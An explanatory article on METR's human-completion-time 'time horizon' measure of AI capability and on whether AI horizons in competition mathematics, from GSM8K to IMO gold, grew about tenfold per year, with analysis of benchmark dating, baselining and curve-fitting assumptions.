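# Tenfold-per-year growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete

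## Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty

The time a skilled person needs to finish a task can serve as a measure of its difficulty. An AI model's time horizon is the length, measured this way, of the tasks it completes about half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizon on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth in competition mathematics is claimed to be faster, at about tenfold a year, from word problems that take a strong solver a few seconds to Olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes.

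In METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues credit the idea to Richard Ngo, who had proposed in 2023 that AI systems be rated by how much time a knowledgeable person would need to match them. In his scheme, a "one-month AGI" outperforms most such people even when they have a month of working hours, about 167, for the task. METR's contribution was to time people on actual tasks and run models on the same ones.

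### Why percentage scores do not join into a trend

For years AI companies reported progress as scores on standardized exams, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts. A percentage score on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage score on another. A test also becomes saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it, which means it can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers then replace it with a harder test, on which scores start near the bottom again. By the beginning of 2025 it seemed hard to build a test that would last, according to *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025). Some test writers also keep only the questions that the best current models get wrong, so low initial scores partly reflect how the questions were selected.

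METR's results illustrate how a single set of tasks can miss much of the progress between models. On METR's shortest tasks, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 succeeded 40% of the time, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%. Every later model that METR ran on them scored between 97% and 100%. On a set of longer tasks, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-3.5 1%, GPT-4 23% and o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, 65%. The short tasks alone would suggest that progress stopped with GPT-4, while the long tasks alone would suggest that there was almost none before it.

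Human completion time puts both sets of tasks on one scale. Every task has a length, whether it takes three seconds or eight hours, regardless of who wrote it or which models existed at the time. A harder test therefore extends the scale, whereas percentage scores on different tests aren't directly comparable. Ratios of time are also meaningful, which a claim of tenfold growth requires. However, equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

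### The tasks and the people METR timed

The March 2025 collection, which METR now calls TH1, combined three sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content | Where the times come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of software work, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password | METR staff, using a purpose-built web app |
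| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning | Paid outside professionals, with researchers' estimates for 21 tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Open-ended machine learning research engineering | Set at 8 hours for every task |

A one-minute task might ask for a simple fact from Wikipedia. A nine-minute task involves finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task involves writing a script that converts data files by rules the solver must infer from examples. One eight-hour task requires writing custom GPU code to make a trading simulation thirty times faster. METR wrote the seconds-long SWAA tasks because the other two sets start at about a minute, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 solve none of the tasks in them. Few tasks fall between the SWAA tasks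 and the bulk of HCAST, which begins at around four minutes, so horizons in that range are poorly measured.

METR calls the people it timed "baseliners." Those who worked on HCAST and RE-Bench were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Including SWAA, baseliners made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

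A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because times on the same task are roughly log-normally distributed, with a long tail of slow attempts. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that using the ordinary average would change task lengths by about 25%.

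The other two sets needed different procedures. For SWAA, METR timed only how long people took to read the question and choose an answer, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, too much for a two-second task. For RE-Bench, METR fixed the time and measured the score. Baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours.

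Some of the task lengths are less certain than the table suggests. METR had no successful baselines for the 21 estimated tasks, so its researchers inferred their lengths from the duration of quality-assurance runs and from similar tasks. According to the January note, most of the longer tasks lack baselines. This matters because the newest models' horizons depend on those tasks. METR also reviewed 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

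Failed attempts are a larger problem. Outside SWAA, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR discarded the rest when it computed task lengths because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early to try a task with better expected earnings. But a task looks shorter than it is when only the quicker or luckier people finish it, and Kwa and colleagues expect that they underestimated the length of the longest tasks for this reason. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the failures counted as evidence, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the absolute horizons deserve much less trust than their growth rate.

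A program in the task environment automatically scores each attempt. If the score is continuous, METR converts it into pass or fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance. For HCAST, that threshold is the target the baseliners were trying to reach. Each model works inside a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR ran each model about eight times on each task.

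### From success rates to a horizon

The pass and fail results then go into a logistic model, an S-shaped curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human completion time of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope determines how quickly success falls off around that point. Kwa and colleagues write the logarithm without a base. If the base is 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β). Choosing a different base only changes the scale of β.

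If a model has a horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a 200-minute task is one doubling above the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%. At 400 minutes it is 23%, and at 50 minutes 65%. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31. The 80% horizon is therefore 2.31 doublings below 100 minutes, or 100 divided by about 5, which is roughly 20 minutes. The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, from 80% at 20 minutes to 23% at 400 minutes.

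The example is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.54 to 0.69.

METR fits h and β separately for each model. The approach draws on item response theory, the statistics behind many human exams, which estimates a question's difficulty from the answers people give. METR instead bases difficulty on human completion times, so one model's horizon does not depend on which other models were tested. Each task in a family of n related tasks gets a weight of 1/√n to keep large families from dominating.

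Because h comes from a fitted curve, it need not match the success rate near that length. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a published horizon of 59 minutes, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that it passed almost 60% of the tasks of one to two hours. It failed all the tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. A curve with only two parameters cannot fit both ends of the data well, and the January note acknowledges that a model that gets better at long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

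The fit also needs some tasks that the model mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 began to solve some of METR's hardest tasks, the central estimate of its horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. For earlier models, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, so a 20% lead of one model over another means very little.

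A common unit lets METR add longer tasks without starting the series again, but it does not prevent saturation. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger collection, TH1.1, and kept the older horizons for the models it had not rerun. By February METR (2026) was describing TH1.1 as nearly saturated too. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third collection, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks, and others estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite.

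### Doubling times and yearly factors

METR estimates the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. A straight line on this plot means the horizon's doubling time is constant. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year.

| Doubling time | In days | Growth factor per year | Time for a tenfold rise |
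|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 365 | 2x | 40 months |
| 7 months | 213 | 3.3x | 23 months |
| 4 months | 122 | 8x | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | 110 | 10x | 12 months |
| 3 months | 91 | 16x | 10 months |

When doubling times are short, small differences between them have large effects. Over two years, the length of tasks AI models can complete grows 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months and 256-fold if it doubles every 3 months. If it doubles every 7 months, it grows about 11-fold.

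Errors in the human times affect the doubling time only if they vary with task length. If METR's baseliners had taken twice as long as they should have on every task, each horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that is large for short tasks and small for long ones would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning its stronger baseliners to the harder tasks, and the published data cannot rule this out.

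### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works on it. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is hard to divide this way, as when someone debugs a complex system and each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

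Models still fail at some tasks shorter than their horizon, as the worked example shows, though people also read the horizon as a length below which a model can be trusted. The failures are not spread evenly. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For an employer who gives it a two-hour task, the main uncertainty is therefore which kind of task it is. When work is hard to check and mistakes are serious, automation may need a success rate of 98% or more to be worthwhile. Taken literally, the curve with a 100-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 puts the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR declines to publish such figures because it estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks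 in each band of length, with far fewer than one in a hundred faulty.

A horizon also depends on the tasks as much as on the model, so a claim such as "AI can now do four-hour tasks" is incomplete unless it names the tasks. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

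A completion time should also specify whose time it is. METR gave outside contractors some repair jobs from one of its own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would predict, though the evidence is thin because there were only a handful of jobs. METR therefore advises reading its two-hour tasks as work that a competent new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project could do in two hours.

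The choice of person can also change the measured growth rate if it affects short and long tasks unequally. Kwa and colleagues found this with SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software repairs. Annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code. METR converted the easiest band, "under 15 minutes", to 3.9 minutes, but its own baseliners averaged 32.9 minutes on four of those tasks. On two tasks from the band of one to four hours, their times were close to the estimates. Rating the easy tasks too short lowered the weaker models' horizons. Claude 3 Opus (2024) had a horizon of 50 seconds, against more than six minutes on METR's own tasks, while the stronger o1 had one of 51 minutes, against 39. The underestimates for easy tasks therefore made growth between the two models look faster than it was.

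## The claim of tenfold growth in competition mathematics

On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for high-school students. He wrote that AI's "reasoning time horizon" had progressed through four tests, which he listed by the time their problems take "top humans": about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO. He gave no dates or yearly rate, so deriving tenfold annual growth from his list requires adding dates.

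The result itself is fairly well supported. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the contestants did, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). OpenAI hired three former IMO medalists to grade each proof, and their grades were unanimous. The IMO did not check those grades, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out, but it certified the same score for Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, which solved the same five problems.

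### The four tests

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI published in October 2021. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the solver has to find her daily earnings ($18). OpenAI's researchers thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

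MATH, also from 2021, contains 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives the example of finding the values of p for which a given condition holds for every positive q.

3(pq² + p²q + 3q² + 3pq) / (p + q) > 2p²q

The bracket factors into q(p + q)(p + 3), so p + q cancels, and dividing by q leaves 3(p + 3) > 2p². That holds for p between −1.5 and 3. But if p is negative, some positive q makes the denominator zero, so the answer is 0 ≤ p < 3. A computer science PhD student scored about 40% on MATH, and the test's creators reported that a three-time IMO gold medalist scored 90%.

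AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a selective contest of 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is easy. *Thinking Machines* (2025) places its difficulty between textbook exercises and Olympiad problems. The first question on one 2024 exam describes a woman who walks nine kilometers and then stops at a coffee shop. It gives her total time at two walking speeds and asks for the total at a third. The solver can find the answer, 204 minutes, with two equations, but later questions are much harder.

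An IMO problem requires a complete written proof, often several pages long, and a correct answer without one would earn almost nothing. Problem 3 in 2025 concerned functions f from the positive integers to themselves for which f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is at most cn for every such f and every n. One solution first proves that f(n) divides nⁿ. It then shows that, unless f(n) = n for all n, every value of f is a power of 2, and uses this to prove that f(n) is at most 4n. Finally, it constructs a function that reaches this bound, so c is 4.

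### Where the minutes come from

Wei's figures for AIME and the IMO roughly match the exam time allowed per problem. AIME contestants have 180 minutes for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each. IMO contestants have 270 minutes for three problems, or 90 minutes each. Wei did this division when he spoke to Scientific American, and in his thread he rounded the results to 10 and 100 minutes.

METR bases human completion time on how long successful attempts take, not on the time allowed. A strong AIME contestant finishes the walking question in a couple of minutes and spends the remaining time on question 15. At the IMO, many contestants work until the session ends without solving the hardest problem, so 90 minutes is too short for that problem and probably too long for the easiest one. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who wrote that competitors "spend" an average of 1.5 hours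 on each problem. That average is the session length divided by the number of problems, and successful solutions may take a different amount of time. *TheBayesian's Shortform* uses the 90-minute figure in a comparison with METR's horizons but concedes that the time taken would be more relevant.

GSM8K and MATH have no time limits. Wei told Scientific American that someone really good at mathematics needs "a second or two" for a grade-school problem, but the 0.1 minutes in the sequence is six seconds. He did not explain the one minute for MATH. Many of its problems come from the AMC contests, which allow three minutes per question, so his figure must be a guess at how fast an excellent solver would be. The lower half of the sequence is therefore based on estimated times for fast solvers, while the upper half is based on the time allowed to all contestants. If medalists usually finish early,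 the upper figures are too long by comparison and the sequence exaggerates the growth.

Timing ordinary people instead of "top humans" wouldn't fix this. A typical twelve-year-old may need a minute or more for the duck problem, but most people would never solve an IMO problem, however long they had. No group, except perhaps IMO contestants, both finds GSM8K a normal test and has a meaningful completion time at the IMO, and Wei cites no timings for the contestants.

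Some retellings also confuse the time a person needs to solve a problem with the time a model spends on it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the host Sonya Huang described a move from models that "reason about math for a tenth of a minute" to systems that reason for a hundred minutes. OpenAI's model did work for hours at the IMO, so the two times happen to be similar at the upper end of that range.

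### Who said tenfold a year

No named person appears to have calculated a yearly rate from Wei's sequence. The closest published statement is in *METR Time Horizons*, which puts recent growth at "about 10x per year", but for METR's software tasks. The figure for mathematics may come from the sequence's three tenfold steps. If they took about three years, growth was tenfold a year.

Whether the thousandfold rise took three years depends on when GSM8K marked the limit of what AI could do, and people who know the field well give very different dates. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* puts the time from struggling with grade-school mathematics to IMO gold at four years, which would mean growth of 5.6x a year. Wei told Scientific American that two years earlier, and even a year and a half earlier, his team was often thinking about fifth-grade homework.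 Those dates would mean 32x or 100x a year. Huang's introduction puts the tenth-of-a-minute level "just a year ago", which would mean 1,000x a year.

The short estimates seem to be based on when people remember researchers using GSM8K, which is later than when models passed it. Noam Brown, Wei's colleague on the project, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison that AI labs were still reporting GSM8K scores with new models in 2024, though by then models had little room left to improve on the test. According to Mint, OpenAI's best model had "breezed through" it in 2023.

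### Dating the steps from scores

Published scores give firmer dates. The table shows when models first scored above 50% by any method and when they first scored at least 90% with one answer per question. IMO percentages are shares of the available points.

| Test | Wei's human time | First above 50% | First at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.1 minutes | October 2021 (55%) | March 2023 (GPT-4, 92%) |
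| MATH | 1 minute | June 2022 (Google's Minerva, 50.3%) | September 2024 (OpenAI's o1, 94.8%) |
| AIME | 10 minutes | September 2024 (o1, 74%) | December 2024 (OpenAI's o3, 96.7%) |
| IMO | 100 minutes | July 2024 (Google DeepMind, 67%) or July 2025 (83%) | Not reached by July 2025 |

OpenAI published the 55% on GSM8K along with the test itself, so there was never a period in which the best model scored far below half. OpenAI had one model write many candidate solutions to each problem and a second model pick the most promising. Without that selection, the score was about a third. Google's PaLM passed half with a single answer per problem in April 2022, which is arguably a fairer starting point. Minerva's 50.3% on MATH also depended on sampling many solutions, with the most common answer counted as the model's. The best models scored about 5% when MATH appeared, according to the Heidelberg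 Laureate Forum. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model from May 2024, solved 12% of the AIME questions, and o1 solved 74% four months later.

The annual growth factor is the ratio of the human times raised to the power of 12 divided by the number of months between the two dates. October 2021 to July 2025 is 45 months, so a ratio of 1,000 gives an annual factor of 1,000^(12/45), or 6.3.

| Start | End | Rise in human time | Months | Growth factor per year |
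|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K above 50%, October 2021 | IMO, July 2025 | 1,000x | 45 | 6x |
| GSM8K above 50% with single answers, April 2022 | IMO, July 2025 | 1,000x | 39 | 8x |
| GSM8K above 50%, October 2021 | IMO, July 2024 | 1,000x | 33 | 12x |
| GSM8K above 90%, March 2023 | AIME above 90%, December 2024 | 100x | 21 | 14x |
| GSM8K above 90%, March 2023 | IMO, July 2025 | 1,000x | 28 | 19x |

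Tenfold growth is within this range, and every rate in the table based on Wei's minutes is well above METR's original 3.3x per year for software. The range corresponds to doubling times of 2.8 to 4.5 months.

The 19x figure is the least reliable because it uses different thresholds at its start and end. It starts when models scored 92% on GSM8K and ends when they had solved five of six IMO problems, or 83%. If the end point were a 90% score at the IMO, the interval would be longer and the rate lower. The 14x figure uses the same threshold at both ends but covers only two of the three steps.

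The 14x and 19x figures also date models inconsistently, using the public release for GPT-4 but OpenAI's announcements for o3 and the IMO model. Using o3's public release in April 2025 would lower the 14x to 9x. The IMO model was unreleased in July 2025, and Wei said that nothing with its mathematical ability would be released for several months. Adding the six-month lag that TheBayesian assumes between the lab and public release lowers the 19x to about 11x.

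Errors in the minutes have a limited effect on the yearly rate. If medalists typically solved the IMO problems in 30 minutes, the total rise would be 300-fold, and the 6x in the first row would become 4.6x. If GSM8K problems took them two seconds and IMO problems the full 90 minutes, the rise would be 2,700-fold and the yearly rate 8x. The total rises differ ninefold, but the yearly rates differ by less than a factor of two because the growth is spread over almost four years. Over 28 months, the same assumptions give 12x and 30x per year.

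The steps were also very uneven. By the 50% rule, AI went from GSM8K to MATH in eight months, a rate of 32x a year, and then took 27 months to get from MATH to AIME, a rate of less than 3x a year. By the 90% rule, the first step took 18 months and the second only three. The tenfold rate is an average over a slow stretch and some very fast ones, so it doesn't describe any of these intervals well, and where the slow stretch falls depends on the threshold.

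### The silver medal of 2024

A year before the gold medals, Google DeepMind tried the 2024 problems with two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the six and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026). Because four of six is more than half, counting this result would make the last step of the sequence a year earlier and double the yearly factor from 6x to 12x. It would also put the steps out of order, since o1 did not pass half on AIME until two months later.

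There are good reasons to leave it out of the sequence. People translated the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every line of a proof, and the systems took up to three days on some solutions. The other entries are language models that read the problems as written. For such models, 2025 is clearly the right year. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), no model did well at first on the March 2025 USAMO, the American national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO. Google announced in May that Deep Think had solved one of the USAMO's medium-hard problems, and gold at the IMO followed in July.

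AlphaProof solved a harder problem in 2024 than any model did in 2025, so 2024 is the better date for when AI of any sort could do the mathematics. But Wei was describing a trend in general-purpose models, and 2025 is more consistent with that. Using 2025 gives a growth rate of 6x to 8x per year on the 50% rule, somewhat below tenfold.

### How far the gold medal supports the last step

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argues that the 2025 IMO result revealed little about new abilities because the five problems the models solved were relatively easy and the sixth was very hard. It uses the MOHS scale, in which Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems from 5 to 50. The IMO normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the five solved problems were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other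 year since 2000 has had five problems rated 25 or below. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40.

The sequence's "100 minutes" is therefore probably too long for the problems the models solved. Epoch AI judged that most of the five can be solved by doing the obvious thing at each step. Problem 3, which involves a divisibility condition, is the clearest case, since plugging in prime numbers is the natural thing to try, and it solves the problem. Problem 6 is about covering a 2025 × 2025 grid with rectangular tiles so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. No system found the right number of tiles, let alone a proof.

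The objection is weaker against a 50% horizon than against claims of a breakthrough, because a model that solves the easy and medium problems of a normal year and none of the hard ones would still get four out of six. But the evidence on medium problems is limited too. Epoch AI ran the public version of Deep Think, a weaker variant of the gold-medal system, on the two problems from 2024 whose answers are easy to check. It failed both in all ten attempts. With only six problems a year, each changes the score by 17 percentage points, so the true success rate on IMO problems in July 2025 could have been some way below 83%.

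Reliability did improve. With one submission, the experimental models produced five complete proofs without a logical gap. Public models had been producing partial solutions with errors that graders considered fairly minor. Epoch AI regards this improvement as the real accomplishment, and greater reliability does raise a model's time horizon.

### Objections to the sequence as a whole

Wei chose the four tests in retrospect, and their human times happen to fall on exact powers of ten. Other tests might not have fit the pattern. However, the AI labs did adopt these tests in this order, and Brown gave the same list on the podcast, with the USAMO in place of the IMO. There is also a subtler selection effect. Labs adopt a test when their models begin to make progress on it and drop it when they have finished with it, so the sequence of tests partly reflects the labs' habits. METR's fitted horizons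 for contest mathematics are a better check because they use several tests and many models. METR found doubling times of two to six months for a group of fields that included contest mathematics, which is equivalent to growth of 4x to 64x a year.

Treating each test as a single length also hides how widely its problems vary. Epoch AI has put AIME, USAMO and IMO problems on one ten-point difficulty scale. The first three AIME questions rate 2 and the last two rate 6, while IMO problems run from 7 to 9. Ordinary school word problems, the level of GSM8K, rate 1. In August 2025, public models solved more than 95% of the problems rated 5 or lower, but the best of them, GPT-5, solved only 69% of those rated 6. By the 50% rule, models had therefore passed AIME most of a year before they were dependable on its hardest questions. MATH includes some AIME problems, so those two points on Wei's list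 also overlap. The difficulty ratings cannot yield a growth rate because, unlike minutes, they have no meaningful ratios.

The move from short answers to proofs is harder to deal with. On the first three tests, a model gets full marks for a correct number or expression, even if it guessed or its reasoning was faulty. At the IMO, graders mark the reasoning. Wei regards this as a separate advance, because training by reward is easier when a program can check the answer, and a natural-language proof can't be checked that way. If he is right, the last step was bigger than the minutes suggest. The human times also cover different work, since the 90 minutes include writing out the proof and the 12 minutes for an AIME question do not. So part of the last tenfold step, for both humans and AI, comes from a change in the kind of task.

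The usual worry with public tests is contamination, which means that a model's training data included the test problems or close copies of them. GSM8K and MATH have been on the internet since 2021, and OpenAI disclosed that it had trained GPT-4 on some of their practice problems. The 2025 IMO problems were new when the models attempted them. Contamination therefore raises the early scores, which makes the early dates too early. If models mastered grade-school problems later than the scores suggest, the thousandfold rise took less time and the growth was faster. Tool use is a similar problem in the middle of the sequence. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* objected to AIME scores that xAI obtained with Python, because contestants work by hand. None of the AIME scores in the table depends on using Python, and the endpoints of the sequence are unaffected.

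Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medalist, pointed out at the time that a team that would struggle for bronze might win gold if its leader gave the students days instead of hours, let all six work on the same problem together, submitted only the best of their attempts and quietly withdrew if none was good enough. Tao declined to comment on AI results whose methods the company had not disclosed beforehand. OpenAI kept to the contestants' time limit, but Brown told Sequoia Capital that the system also relied on a great deal of parallel computation, and he would not go into detail. The computation used per answer differs enormously between the 2021 GSM8K score and the 2025 IMO score. The yearly factor therefore measures what the best-resourced system of each date could do, without adjusting for the computation it used.

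## Time horizons estimated from mathematics tests

Wei's sequence treats every problem on a test as equally long. In its July 2025 comparison of fields, METR instead estimated how long each problem takes a person and fitted a horizon to each model's results, as it does for software. On AIME-style exams, the horizon doubled about every three months, which is growth of 16x a year. That rate depends heavily on how METR estimated those times.

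### Human times for AIME questions

The model results came from Epoch AI, which runs models on practice exams in the AIME format. METR had no timings of contestants on individual questions, so Thomas Kwa, who had sat the AIME four times, estimated how long contestants should spend on each. He assumed that the 15 questions take the full 180 minutes, that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest, and that the times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. These assumptions give just under 5 minutes for the first question and about 24 for the last.

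Kwa then adjusted each question's length for the chance of failure. If a question takes 24 minutes and one contestant in ten solves it, contestants spend an average of 240 minutes in total for each success, so METR counts it as a 240-minute question. Kwa estimated the chances of success for someone who scores about 10 out of 15, which is roughly the top 250 in the United States. They fall from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last, so the adjusted lengths run from about 5 minutes to about 4 hours, which is longer than the whole exam.

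This adjustment affects the growth rate as well as the horizons. It increases the range of question lengths from 2.3 doublings to 5.6, so progress from the first question to the last over a given period counts as 2.4 times as many doublings. Without the adjustment, the same results would give a doubling time of about seven months, or roughly 3x a year, which is close to METR's original rate for software.

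Some adjustment seems reasonable, since a question that nine out of ten strong contestants fail to solve is harder than "24 minutes" suggests. But the size of the adjustment depends on the reference group. The best AIME contestants rarely fail, so for them the lengths would stay closer to the fivefold range. METR chose a weaker contestant to match the skill level of its other baseliners. It made no such adjustment for its software tasks, where it discarded failed attempts. The 16x for mathematics and the 3.3x for software are therefore not directly comparable.

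For MATH, Kwa built a simple app and timed himself working on practice problems, without a calculator, until he had four examples at each of the test's five difficulty levels. He got 24 of 28 right and adjusted the times for his success rate at each level. These times were measured, but they come from one person and a few problems per level.

### Fitting a horizon to an overall score

METR normally needs to know which tasks a model passed, but most published scores are a single percentage for the whole test. That isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope. In such cases METR assumes a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and looks for the horizon h that satisfies

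s = (1/n) Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6(log₂ h − log₂ tᵢ)))

where s is the model's score, n is the number of problems and tᵢ is the human time for problem i.

Suppose a test has three problems, which take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes. A model with a 40-minute horizon should solve them 86%, 65% and 35% of the time, for an overall score of 62%. So if a model scores 62% on this test, its estimated horizon is 40 minutes.

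The method becomes unreliable when a model has nearly solved a test. On the same three problems, raising the score from 89% to 93% doubles the implied horizon from 320 to 640 minutes. The assumed slope also matters more at high scores. If the true slope were 1.2, a score of 89% would imply a horizon of only about 130 minutes. METR saw this error on a programming test with a steep slope, where the method gave high-scoring models horizons that were much too long.

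The AIME estimate avoids most of these problems. Epoch AI's data give each model's success rate on each question, so METR could fit the slope instead of assuming it. The slope was similar for weak and strong models, which suggests that Kwa's estimated times track difficulty reasonably well. When METR applied the cruder method to AIME scores from other sources, it found even faster growth, probably because those sources lacked models from early 2024. On METR's own tasks, the two methods usually agreed to within 25%.

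In its summary, METR grouped contest mathematics with science questions and software. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in this group. The summary did not give a separate horizon for each mathematics test.

### Project Euler

Project Euler is a website that publishes computational mathematics problems, each with a single number as its answer. Solving one usually takes both a mathematical idea and a program. The site records how long after publication each registered user first submits the right answer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) compares these times with 3,840 attempts by AI models on 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026.

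The clock starts when the problem appears, even if a solver first looks at it the next day. Holmes and Schmitt therefore used only the five fastest solvers of each problem, who probably started right away, and took the geometric mean of their times. These five can differ from problem to problem, and a fixed panel of strong solvers would probably need longer, so the resulting horizons are more likely too short than too long.

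| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 90% interval | 80% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.28 | 2.74 to 10.14 | 1.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.38 | 1.77 to 9.25 | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.57 | 1.75 to 5.03 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.82 | 1.21 to 3.05 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.38 to 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.04 |

The 50% horizons of the top three models are partly extrapolations, since only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than those horizons. Their 80% horizons rest on more problems and are nearly identical, so their order means little. The choice of curve matters less. Holmes and Schmitt also fitted a simpler curve, in which each extra minute of human time carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, and got 4.07 hours for GPT-5.4.

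To estimate the growth rate, they fitted a line through the models that set a new record at release. The 50% horizon doubled about every 75 days, or 29x a year. They present this rate as a description of their data, not a stable law, because it rests on only seven points, each of which depends on the human baseline.

The earliest point, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is especially weak because the model succeeded in only 15% of its attempts and its interval spans a factor of five. Growth from the first to the last model would be about 16x a year if the series started with the next record holder, OpenAI's o4-mini of April 2025, and more than 30x if it started with GPT-5 in August 2025. The rate is therefore very uncertain, but all of these starting points give more than tenfold growth a year.

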